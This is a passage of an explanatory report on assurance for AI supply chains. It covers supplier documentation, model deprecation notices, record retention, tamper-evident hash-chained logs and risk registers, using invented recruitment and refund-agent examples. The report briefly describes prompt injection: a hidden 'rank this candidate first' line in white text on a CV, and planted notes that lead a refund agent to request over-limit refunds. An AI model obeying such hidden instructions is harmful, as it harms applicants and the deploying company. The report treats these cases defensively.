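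The written agreement can be hard to arrange. The ranking company may get its language model through a cloud service and have no contract with the developer. An AI agent may call a search engine whose owner doesn't know the agent exists. Schnurr therefore proposes that each company use its existing contracts to collect the information it needs from its direct supplier. This seems more workable than a separate agreement with everyone, but Article 25 mostly doesn't specify what companies further up the chain owe each other, so one weak contract could leave every company below it without the information it needs.

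Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly excluding high-risk uses in their terms, unless their conduct shows that they accepted such a use. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. Technology suppliers have an interest in narrow duties, although the paper states that its views are the author's own. If regulators adopt the idea, the ranking company will need to read a model's terms before building on it.

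### What the commercial pack proves

The law entitles most buyers to little documentation, so they rely on documents that suppliers assemble for sales. The table shows how the usual ones apply to the ranking software.

| Document | Who checks it | What the buyer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The model's developer, sometimes with outside testers | How a named model performed in the developer's tests | How the model performs inside the ranking software |
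| SOC 2 report | An independent accounting firm | Whether the design of the security controls was suitable and, in a Type II report, whether they worked over a stated period | Whether the rankings are accurate or fair |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company runs a management system for AI within a stated scope | Whether any particular model or product is safe |
| AI security questionnaire | The supplier itself, unless it pays for an audit | Which controls the supplier says it has | Whether those controls exist and work |
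| Contract | Nobody in advance | What the supplier owes if something changes or goes wrong | Whether it will happen |

Of these documents, only the system card is mainly about the model's behaviour. But it describes that behaviour in the developer's own test setup, and Gringras's experiments showed how much scores can change when the software around a model differs.

SOC 2 is an American reporting standard for service companies. In a SOC 2 report on software that ranks job applicants, an auditor might confirm that only six employees can edit the software's prompt and that people who leave the company lose access within a day. These controls matter because anyone who can edit the prompt can change every ranking. The report would not normally show whether an applicant can reach the top of the list by hiding "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV. Buyers should also check which services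 and months the report covers, and read the exceptions the auditor found.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. DQS, a certification body, describes certification as an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance. The audit covers how the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and records decisions. A certified company could still release software that it has found ranks older applicants lower, if it followed its procedure and the right manager accepted the risk.

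Organisations that benefit from certification are fairly open about its limits. BSI, which promotes the standard to companies, says the standard doesn't guarantee compliance with any single regulation. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out that such standards deal mainly with organisational practices, while the AI Act targets individual systems. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells customers that its certificate covers its management process for a specified list of services and that customers are not "automatically certified by association". The ranking company therefore can't present its cloud supplier's certificate as its own, and a buyer should check that the product it wants is on the list.

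A published questionnaire saves buyers from writing their own questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) covers governance, security, privacy and operational resilience, with space for suppliers to justify their answers and give evidence. For example, one question is whether the company reviews its audit policies annually. A supplier can easily answer "yes" without showing what the review found, so the evidence is usually more useful than the answer.

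Suppliers can publish their answers in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and a supplier can add a badge by passing an automated check. Neither the self-assessment nor the badge requires an outside audit. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can build on an existing ISO certificate or SOC 2 engagement. A buyer who sees only the programme's name on a website could easily mistake one level for the other.

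A contract can oblige the supplier to produce evidence about the software later. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework for AI in criminal justice, advises agencies to negotiate continuing monitoring and assessment into vendor contracts where appropriate, and at a minimum to discuss with the vendor how to handle reassessment triggers and access to data. Agencies should do this before signing, while the vendor still wants the sale.

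### Layers of disclosure

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some of what buyers want. A full penetration-test report may explain how to break into a system, and a transcript of a successful attack on a chatbot's filter shows how to repeat it. Source code, model weights and internal documents may be trade secrets. Schnurr notes that suppliers may also regard performance figures as commercially sensitive, even when a customer needs them to show that its own system is accurate.

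Suppliers usually compromise by disclosing in layers. Anyone can read a public summary of what the product is for, what it does and how it works in general terms. The summary should state which version it describes. Serious buyers receive test results, test methods and the SOC 2 report after signing a confidentiality agreement. The supplier may let buyers inspect the most sensitive material without copying it. For example, a buyer's specialist may read the full security report in a supervised meeting or a view-only online room and take notes.

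Buyers object that they can't verify undisclosed information, and the layers only partly solve this problem. The supplier chooses what goes into the summary. A buyer that spends two hours reading a report can't rerun its tests, and six months later it has only its own notes to show why it trusted the product. Confidentiality agreements also stop information from moving down the chain. For example, the ranking company might read the model developer's bias tests but be forbidden to show them to the warehouse operator, whose applicants are the people affected.

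Schnurr suggests giving highly sensitive information to a regulator or to a trusted third party that would check it and keep it confidential. The companies could arrange the third-party option by contract. Sending the information to a regulator instead of the customer would need official guidance, because Article 25 creates a duty to help the customer.

Suppliers have a strong case for withholding a working attack, which is dangerous until they have fixed the weakness. Failure rates and plain descriptions of the failures aren't dangerous, so buyers can reasonably insist on both.

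A buyer can also run its own tests without access to confidential information. The warehouse operator could feed in 300 past applications and have its recruiters judge the results. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1%, at a 95% confidence level. For a company with 20,000 applicants a year, that is up to about 200 seriously wrong rankings a year.

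### Notice of change

Schnurr wants suppliers to volunteer information about changes that could affect risk, because buyers can't ask about an update they haven't heard of.

The simplest protection is a fixed model version. Many developers offer a dated name for a specific version, and often a general name without a date. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after its dated version shut down and, if so, which model it would refer to. OpenAI's schedule lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Even when the model version is fixed, a supplier may still change a filter, prompt or tool around it.

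Providers also retire fixed versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Both appear to be general models, but they got three months' notice, and the schedule doesn't include a reason. OpenAI retires customers' fine-tuned versions together with the original model, so a company can lose a model it trained further on its own data.

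In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The notice period for Claude Opus 4.5 was exactly 60 days, from 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027. Anthropic also publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model, which may help customers more than the formal notice because they can plan a year ahead.

These periods can differ depending on how customers access the model. Anthropic emails customers who use its own interface but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves, and some platforms set their own dates. Snowflake scheduled the end of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May 2026, about six weeks before Anthropic's date (*Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*). According to OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT app users had 15 days' notice before it removed GPT-4o from the app in February 2026, while nothing changed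 at that point for companies that had built software on the model. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, OpenAI removed the app's older models without notice, as Willison (2025) reported, but it soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

Suppliers also publish changelogs. OpenAI's *Changelog* for early November 2026 lists a cybersecurity model, two image models and outgoing phone calls for voice software. These entries are useful to engineers, but a recruiter at the warehouse is unlikely to read them and would find nothing in them about job applicants.

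Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, explain why users can lose track of a system even when its supplier behaves responsibly. Update opacity arises when users can't tell why an updated system gives a different output for the same input. There may be no usable record of the change, or users may be unable to get the record in time or understand it.

The paper's example is an imagined system that advises emergency doctors whether to transfer stroke patients to a specialist centre. After eight months, new software in the hospitals' scanners changes the images, so the supplier retrains the model. Overall performance improves slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms. The doctors have learned from experience when to trust the system, and some of what they learned is now wrong.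 If a patient is harmed, the supplier can show that the system complied and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor on duty knew about the change.

Announcing every update wouldn't solve this, because busy people would stop reading. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold for updates that stay within the approved limits. The supplier measures the system at launch, giving a set of results m(t₀), and again after each update, giving m(tᵢ). It informs users when the distance Δ between the two exceeds a chosen limit ε:

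Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

The distance can be as simple as the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the ranking software shortlists 30% of applicants over 55 at launch, then 28%, 26% and 24% after three updates, while its other results stay the same. With a limit of 5 percentage points, the third update triggers a notice because the total change since launch is 6 points. A supplier that compared each version only with the previous one would see three changes of 2 points and send no notice.

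The rule depends heavily on what the supplier measures. If it doesn't track older applicants separately, their falling share may never reach the threshold. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and limits to each case and say researchers still need to test how different kinds of notice affect users.

They also want notices to suit the reader. In the stroke example, a doctor sees a one-line notice that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ and can tap it for details. Managers get a summary and auditors get the full record. The hospital acknowledges the notice so that people can later establish who knew.

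Buyers can write much of this into a contract. The warehouse operator could require notice of any change to the model, prompt, filters or connected tools, with a short account of what the supplier retested and how the results changed. It could also ask to run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks. The ranking company may get only 60 days' notice of a new model from the developer, so the operator can't sensibly demand 90, but it can require the company to forward the developer's notice within a few days. Otherwise the company might spend 50 days on its own tests before telling the operator, which would then have only ten days to prepare.

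## How long records are kept, and in what form

A notice of change helps a customer only if someone can still establish what the system was like before. The warehouse operator may need to know this years later, when a rejected applicant complains or an authority opens a case. Answering then requires that the companies kept the relevant records and can show that nobody has altered them.

### Retention periods

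The table gives the minimum periods as the law stands on 6 December 2026. The periods under the AI Act come from Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. Those under the Code come from the Future of Life Institute's copy. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes that the July amendments made, none of which concerns a retention period. The periods under the American laws come from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the Californian law as enacted, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that replaced the RAISE Act's original text.

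| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | What starts the clock | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity (Article 18) | Provider of a high-risk system | 10 years | The system goes on the market or into service | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automatic logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | A period suited to the purpose, at least 6 months | Not stated; presumably the creation of each log | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
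| General-purpose model documentation, including earlier versions (Code) | Signatories | 10 years | The model goes on the market | Now |
| Copy of the same documentation (Article 54) | EU representative of a developer based elsewhere | 10 years | The model goes on the market | Now |
| Descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safety measures (Code) | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | 10 years | The model goes on the market | Now |
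| Serious-incident records (Code) | Signatories whose models have systemic risk | 5 years | The date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later | Now |
| Information redacted from published documents (SB 53) | Frontier developers | 5 years | Not stated | Now |
| Information redacted from published documents (RAISE Act) | Frontier developers | 5 years | Not stated | From 1 January 2027 |

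The EU's ten-year retention periods start at launch, regardless of how long the product stays in use. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 18*, the provider of ranking software that goes on sale in January 2028 must keep the file available until January 2038. If the warehouse is still using the same version in 2039, the provider may already have thrown the file away. The Code has the same weakness, because signatories must keep earlier versions of their model documentation, but a version written nine years after launch has to be kept for only one more year.

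In 2024 NTIA favoured keeping records for as long as a system is in development or use, plus some years. Commenters suggested three or seven. According to the National Law Review, the original RAISE Act would also have counted from the end of use, requiring developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as they deployed the model and for five years afterwards. The current text specifies only five years. Counting from the end of use seems better, since complaints can arise for as long as people use a system, although it makes storage costs harder to predict.

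The American duties are also narrow. They cover only what a developer has removed from a published document, so a developer that redacts nothing doesn't have to keep anything under these provisions. The provisions don't mention raw test results.

For general-purpose models, the Act itself sets a retention period only for the representative's copy of the documentation. A developer based in the EU that hasn't signed the Code must keep its documentation up to date, but doesn't appear to have to keep old versions for any fixed period.

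Logs have the shortest retention period, and this will probably cause the most trouble. If the warehouse rejects an applicant in January and she learns in September that software ranked her, the log may already have been lawfully deleted. The technical file will describe the software at length but not what it did with her application. Six months is only a minimum, and for recruitment a suitable period is arguably at least as long as applicants have to bring a claim.

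### Explaining a past decision

Suppose the warehouse rejected an applicant in March 2028 and a court asks why in 2030. To explain the result, the companies need to show what the software received, what it returned and how it was configured that day. To show that they were right to rely on that configuration, they need the evidence and the approval behind it. That means keeping:

- the application exactly as the model received it, and the model's raw output before other software turned it into a rank
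- the versions of the model and the prompt, and the settings that control randomness
- the safeguard settings, such as which filters were on and whether a recruiter had to confirm rejections
- the evaluation code and raw outputs from the tests before release, because nobody can re-examine a summary score
- the approval, with its date, conditions and any objections.

A product name doesn't establish which model answered. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) points out that two requests under the same label can differ in model version, computing effort and whether the model searched the web. A fallback model may have answered because the intended one was unavailable.

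Researchers can also fail to record which model they tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit in which models decided on funding for start-ups with invented founders, logged 248,400 requests over several rounds. In the first round, the researchers saved the prompt but not the identity of the model that the provider served. They can therefore rule out a change in the prompt as the cause of later differences in GPT-4.1's answers, but they have no record of which version gave the early answers.

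A record of a decision also has to contain more than the outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the inputs, the rejected alternatives and the rule or model version behind each choice. The advice concerns AI agents, but it also applies to launch meetings. If the head of recruitment objected that the testers had used too few applications by second-language writers, the record should include her objection and the reason her colleagues overruled it. Companies may be reluctant to write this down, because a recorded objection can look bad in court. But without it, nobody can later tell whether the company considered and accepted a risk or missed it.

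The same work distinguishes re-evaluating a decision from asking a model to justify it afterwards. If someone asks the language model in 2030 why it ranked the applicant low in 2028, the model will probably give a plausible reason, but that reason is new text and isn't evidence of what happened.

### Rerunning it, and what happens when the model is gone

A rerun requires everything needed for an explanation, plus a working copy of the model, the code and the software environment. Even then, the result may differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends a structured record of every test run but warns that the record doesn't guarantee identical output, because output can also depend on details such as how the server grouped requests. Accordingly, the Code's definition of reproducibility calls only for "consistent" evaluation results.

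Much of the variation is deliberate, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the ranking software rejects a particular application seven times in ten, rerunning a rejection has a 30% chance of giving a different answer even though nothing has changed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) adds that an auditor can't tell whether a difference comes from randomness, a new model version or a changed input unless the records identify the version and configuration. It proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match and why any differ.

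Hosted models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines, are harder to rerun because the customer can't keep a copy. They can change while keeping the same name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that an update to an OpenAI model in November 2024 shifted a standard measure of prediction error by nearly half a unit in a day. They can also be withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen hosted models it studied were no longer available just over two months after the last measurement. Nobody can repeat the measurements on those ten, but the raw outputs survive, and anyone with access can still check the conclusions against them.

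The company therefore can't rerun a retired model, but it may still be able to explain the decision if it stored the model's outputs. It can also still test its own software. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that can run the original command again using the model's stored answers. In the applicant's case, this could show that the model rated her highly but a fault in the company's code put her at the bottom of the list. Running her application through the successor model would be what *NovaFabric* calls "a new experiment" and wouldn't explain the 2028 rejection.

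The company can also have stored outputs regraded, but automatic graders are often hosted models themselves. *CARE-MH* (2026) found that one mental-health benchmark was no longer fully reproducible because the commercial models that graded it had been retired, and newer graders gave different scores to identical answers. The grader's version, settings and original judgements therefore also belong in the archive.

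Most failed reruns had causes other than model retirement. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that retirement was the only obstacle specific to language models, and that the studies otherwise had the same problems as other research in the field. Eight of the studies did not name the model they used.

The notice period before a model's retirement is the last chance to rerun disputed decisions or fill gaps in the evidence. A company that expects to need reruns for years could choose a model with downloadable weights and store a copy, though it would need enough computing power to run it. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* suggests this approach for regulatory submissions.

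### Showing that nobody has altered the records

The simplest protections are administrative. Each document has a version number, and a changelog states what changed, when and why. Few people can write to the archive, and those who ran a test or benefit from its result can't edit its record. The Code requires signatories to protect model documentation from unintended alterations and to add a dated, numbered changelog entry to every update of their Safety and Security Framework. These measures catch most accidental changes, but someone with enough access can rewrite the changelog along with the file.

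A cryptographic hash makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

On 10 January, the ranking company stores an evaluation file containing the line "second-language applications: 78% agreement with recruiters". It computes the file's hash, A, and emails A to the warehouse operator. In November, shortly before the contract renewal, someone at the company changes 78 to 87. The operator's auditor computes the hash of the file now in the archive and gets B. Since A and B differ, the auditor knows this isn't the file from January. The auditor can't tell from the hashes who changed the file,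 when, or which line is different, and needs a backup to recover the 78.

The check works because the operator had its own copy of A. If the company had stored A only beside the file, the editor could have replaced it with B. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this harder by linking the entries in a log. Each event eᵢ, such as a test or a deployment approval, gets a hash that also depends on the previous one:

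hᵢ = SHA-256(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters the record of the January test, its hash no longer matches. If they also recompute that hash, the next entry no longer matches the new hash. A checking program reports the first mismatch.

Someone who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recompute every later hash, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that trusting the log's operator fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. So an outsider should hold the latest hash. With a trusted timestamp, an independent service signs the hash and the time, which shows that the content existed by then without revealing it. According to *Mandato* (2026), EU law presumes the integrity of records with a "qualified" timestamp, one from an officially recognised service.

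Hashes can also link a decision to the document it was based on. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes comparing the hash of the application the AI evaluated with the hash of the original in the agency's files, so that an applicant can check that the AI evaluated the right document.

Hashing supports what *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) calls an "existence and integrity proof". A hash can't prove that the 78% was correct, that the test applications were typical or that the named tester did the work. It also can't show that the company ran the test five times and stored only the best result. Logging each planned test before it starts would help with this last problem, because a missing result would leave a visible gap.

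### When the law requires deletion

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the data's purpose requires. A rejected applicant's CV and the model's assessment of it are both personal data. The company therefore cannot keep everything, even though that would be the easiest way to prepare for unknown future questions.

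The AI Act settles part of the conflict by requiring logs to be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The ten-year rule for the technical file has no such exception, but a provider can usually describe its software and tests without identifying any applicants.

Bias tests are the hardest case for record-keeping. To find out whether the software disadvantages an ethnic minority, the company may need applicants' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a of the amended Act allows the company to use this data under strict conditions. The company must record why it needed the data, and delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, nobody can repeat the test on the same people, but the company can keep the method and the overall results.

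The usual solution is to store personal data separately. The ranking company could keep test results and approvals for ten years, but hold the applications in a restricted archive and delete them sooner. A random number would link the two sets of records until the applications are deleted.

Redaction lets a company keep a transcript for longer, but removing the name may not hide the person's identity if the text mentions "the only female crane instructor in Ghent". Redaction also changes the file's hash, so the company should hash the redacted version too and record who made it. If it hashes each transcript separately, it can delete one without affecting the checks on the others. Aggregation, which replaces individual records with totals, removes more personal detail but makes it impossible to explain an individual rejection. Totals for very small groups can still identify people.

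Some systems keep only hashes. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) does this by default for prompts and responses, to limit the data it stores. If the rejected applicant still has the exact file she submitted, its hash can confirm that the software received that file, but not how the software interpreted it.

Tests on invented people avoid most of the conflict, and the company can keep them as long as it likes. But invented CVs may lack the oddities that cause mistakes with real ones, so they can't replace every test on real applications.

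When a dispute begins or seems likely, a company can impose a legal hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion of the relevant records. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed in legal claims. The hold should cover only records that bear on the dispute and end when the dispute does, since one complaint doesn't justify keeping every applicant's CV. A hold can't recover deleted records, so it comes too late if the operator deletes its logs after six months and the applicant complains in the eighth.

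## How a risk register ties each risk to its evidence

A risk register gives each risk an entry that records its owner, its rating, the company's response and the evidence that the response works. This lets someone start from a risk and find the right test report. Without that link, a company can keep every report for ten years and still be unable to tell a customer whether a particular risk is under control.

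### One entry, field by field

Srivastava works through the example of a customer-support agent that answers questions about company policy and can start refunds up to a set limit. The agent, its tests and all the counts are invented, so they are not evidence about any real system. The table shows one of the agent's risks as a register entry. The job titles and affected customers are additions to Srivastava's example and are also fictional.

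| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A note that the agent retrieves contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows it and requests a refund above its limit, and the payment goes through. |
| Affected people | The company, which loses the money, and customers whose genuine refunds wait while it investigates |
| Severity | Moderate; the company could recover part of the money |
| Likelihood | The agent requested an over-limit refund in 3 of 20 tests with planted notes; nobody knows how often real notes contain such instructions |
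| Mitigation | A separate authorisation service checks every refund against the limit, whatever the model has written |
| Testable claim | The service rejects over-limit refunds, and the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is at most 0.10 |
| Evidence record | An independent reviewer forced 60 over-limit requests and none completed; versions and date attached |
| Remaining risk | A failure rate of up to 0.060 per forced attempt |
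| Owner | Head of customer support |
| Approver | Finance director |
| Review date | Day 30 of the pilot |
| Reassessment trigger | A completed over-limit refund, a failed drill, or a new version of the model, a tool or the authorisation service |

The scenario needs more detail than companies tend to give it. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources affected and the expected result. Its example is a construction crew that cuts an unprotected cable and takes a company's financial systems offline. An entry that just reads "prompt injection", the usual name for attacks with hidden instructions, gives only the threat, so nobody could tell which test is relevant.

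Severity should describe the harm that would occur if the safeguards did nothing. Srivastava doesn't allow a company to lower the severity rating because a safeguard exists. Otherwise a serious danger with strong safeguards would look trivial and get little testing, even though the safeguards need testing most.

NIST's template has twelve fields, including the cost of the response, the owner and the current status. It has no field for a testable claim, the evidence, the approver or a trigger. One of its sample responses is to install an application that keeps an inventory of software, which a company could mark as complete once the application is installed. A testable claim goes further by stating what the mitigation should achieve, in terms that a test could contradict.

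NIST allows extra fields and suggests a linked "risk detail record" for assumptions, the people involved in decisions, and the dates of the last and next assessments. Keeping these details in a separate record makes the register short enough for executives to read. For an AI system, though, it is probably better to keep the claim and a link to the evidence in the register entry itself, because these are the parts a change is most likely to affect.

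A column headed "mitigation" also doesn't show how far each safeguard has progressed. Srivastava distinguishes a safeguard that has only been recorded from one whose design has been reviewed, one whose effect a team has measured, and one whose measured effect an independent party has verified.

The remaining risk should never be left blank or recorded as zero. If the company can't estimate it, it should say so in the entry and explain why. For example, the refund policy might harm some customers even when the agent follows it perfectly. Srivastava explicitly abstains from estimating that risk because the example has no data on outcomes. Insurance against fraud counts as transferring the risk, because the wrong refund still happens but someone else pays for it.

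### Hazard logs in the NHS

Health services keep a similar record, called a hazard log, for software that could harm patients. In England, this work is governed by two standards dating from 2009, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that use their products. Manufacturers must appoint a clinical safety officer.

eHealth Ireland's *Digital Clinical Safety Hazard Assessment Guide* lists the typical contents of a risk register: the hazard, its possible causes, the potential harm, an initial rating, the proposed mitigation, the actions taken and a revised rating. The initial rating and the actions are dated, so a reader can check whether anyone acted before the rating fell.

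Some hazard logs link risks to evidence better than NIST's template does. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, which covers shared specifications for exchanging health records, refers to supporting evidence and records the status of each action. The clinical safety officer must approve every version. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* similarly requires a record of "what decisions were taken, when and why", with references to the programme's other safety documents.

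*Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), by the clinical-safety consultancy Safehand, reports enormous variation in what organisations enter in the "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" columns. The standard doesn't define existing controls.

Anyone reading a risk register should check which safeguards the first rating already counts. For example, two hospitals might use the same prescribing software and have a pharmacist check every prescription. One leaves the pharmacist out of its initial rating, so it rates the risk of a wrong dose "high" and later revises it to "low". The other counts the pharmacist from the start and goes from "medium" to "low". The first hospital appears to have achieved more, although both have the same safeguards. NIST's terms can cause the same confusion, because NIST describes current risk as risk that management has already partly addressed,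 but its template defines current likelihood as an estimate before any response.

The current NHS standards date from 2018, and NHS England acknowledges in its *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* that they don't adequately address AI. Focus groups in 2025 wanted to keep mandatory standards but named AI governance as a gap and considered enforcement insufficient. Health bodies need only "have regard to" the standards for now, although recent legislation would let new versions bind both them and their IT suppliers. The consultation on changes closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

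### What a risk score hides

Registers often rank risks by multiplying likelihood by severity. NIST calls the product "exposure". The method is quick, and it can rank risks badly.

Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, where each step up is a tenfold increase. A likelihood of 1 is one event in 100,000 conversations, and a severity of 1 is a loss of €10.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Score | Average loss per conversation |
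|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund paid twice | 1 in 100 (rated 4) | €100 (rated 2) | 8 | €1 |
| Refund above the limit | 1 in 1,000 (rated 3) | €1,000 (rated 3) | 9 | €1 |
| Leak of customer records | 1 in 100,000 (rated 1) | €100,000 (rated 5) | 5 | €1 |

All three risks cost the same on average, but multiplying their ratings makes the leak look little more than half as serious as the others. The ratings are ordinal, meaning they only put things in order. Multiplying them treats a 4 as twice a 2, but on this scale a 4 means a hundred times as much. Srivastava therefore rules out multiplying ordinal ratings.

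The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, a response to drafts of NIST's guidance, recommends replacing numerical weights with the monetary impact and exposure of each risk. The institute has an interest in this recommendation because it promotes a competing method based on money, but it is right that monetary amounts, unlike ranks, can be meaningfully multiplied by probabilities.

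An average loss can also mislead, because the company could absorb a duplicated €100 refund every day but might be ruined by a single leak. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one stress scenario for each high-consequence risk, showing how large the loss would be in a severe but plausible case and whether the organisation could withstand it. This doesn't require estimating a probability. Harms such as discrimination or loss of dignity stay in their own categories, because adding them to refund losses would mean putting a price on them that few people would accept.

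The likelihood may be little more than a guess. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art, although the EU Code requires "state of the art" methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but this is harder for a general-purpose AI system, which works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The paper concentrates on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so the problem is probably milder for a refund agent with a narrow task and thousands of conversations to learn from. Even there, a likelihood of "2" looks the same in the register whether it came from a thousand tests or from a suggestion in a meeting.

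Multiplying failure rates can also make safeguards look stronger together than they are. Suppose the authorisation service fails in 10% of bad cases and a human approver fails in 20%. If the failures are independent, both fail in 2% of bad cases. But if both rely on the same faulty customer record, they may fail together in as many as 10%. Srivastava would record the range from 0 to 10% unless the company has shown that the failures are independent.

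### Claims with thresholds set in advance

A company can avoid some of this guesswork by deciding how much failure it would tolerate and then testing whether the system stays within that limit. NIST similarly distinguishes risk appetite, a broad statement of acceptable risk, from risk tolerance, which is narrower and preferably measurable. In its example, the appetite is that email should work for most of the day, and the tolerance is that it must not be down for more than five minutes during core hours. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion NIST document, gives more examples.

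Srivastava gives every important claim one of four statuses:

- Supported (bounded). The evidence is adequate, but only for the stated versions, users, conditions and period. If the claim concerns a rate, the upper confidence bound must be no higher than a threshold that the company set before the test.
- Refuted. Sound evidence shows that the system broke a required condition.
- Unresolved. Something important is missing or too uncertain.
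- Not applicable. The record explains why, so that a reviewer can disagree.

"Unresolved" is perhaps the most useful of these, because a risk score has no equivalent. A team that has run no tests must still enter a number for likelihood, and a low number suggests that the risk is small even though nobody has tested it.

In the invented refund example, planted notes made the agent request a refund above the limit in 3 of 20 initial tests. The company had claimed that such notes could never override its refund policy, so one violation was enough to refute the claim.

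The team that built the agent also forced it to send 25 over-limit refund requests to test whether the payment system would stop them. None of the refunds completed. The threshold was a failure rate of 0.10, and no failures in 25 requests can seem comfortably below that.

They aren't quite enough. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

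(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

The figure is 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves half of the remaining 5% at each end. With no failures in 25 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.137. A system that fails more than one time in ten could plausibly produce 25 clean results, so the claim stays Unresolved. The company also hadn't tested how quickly it would detect a wrong refund.

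The company then adds an independent authorisation service, and a reviewer from outside the build team runs 60 forced attempts. The planted notes still lead the agent to request excessive refunds, but none of the 60 completes. The bound is now 0.060, below the threshold, so the claim is Supported for that version and period.

With this formula, 36 clean trials would have been enough. A one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end, requires only 29, a figure Srivastava also gives. After 30 clean trials, the claim would be Supported under the one-sided method but Unresolved under the two-sided one. A company should choose the method when it sets the threshold, before it has a reason to prefer either.

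Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and represent the conditions that the claim covers. If the reviewer had sent 12 different requests five times each, and every repeat behaved like the original, the company would have had only 12 independent trials and a bound of 0.265. The bound applies to each forced attempt, not to each conversation with a customer, because most customers never try to exceed the limit.

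A threshold can also be too lenient. A check meant to reject every over-limit refund should do far better than nine in ten. If one of the 60 refunds had gone through, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.089, which still meets the 0.10 threshold. Srivastava intends 0.10 only for a restricted pilot with human approval and notes that a general release would need a far lower limit. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.001 would take 2,995 trials without a failure, even with the one-sided method.

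Setting the threshold early at least lets people argue about it before they know the result. It also prevents anyone from seeing 25 trials without a failure and then deciding that a failure rate of 0.15 is good enough. But a threshold for the failure rate doesn't limit the harm from a single failure, and it doesn't cover risks that nobody thought to register.

The agent in the example doesn't get full approval even after the second test, because the company also claims that no unauthorised refund is ever completed and has no evidence on this from realistic operation. Instead, the agent gets a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets. The 5% cap only limits how many customers a failure could affect, so the company still relies on the authorisation service to stop unauthorised refunds.

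### When one risk needs two kinds of evidence

Two things have to go wrong before the company loses money: the agent must request an excessive refund, and the payment system must let it through. Srivastava separates these steps in a formula for the average loss:

E[L] = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

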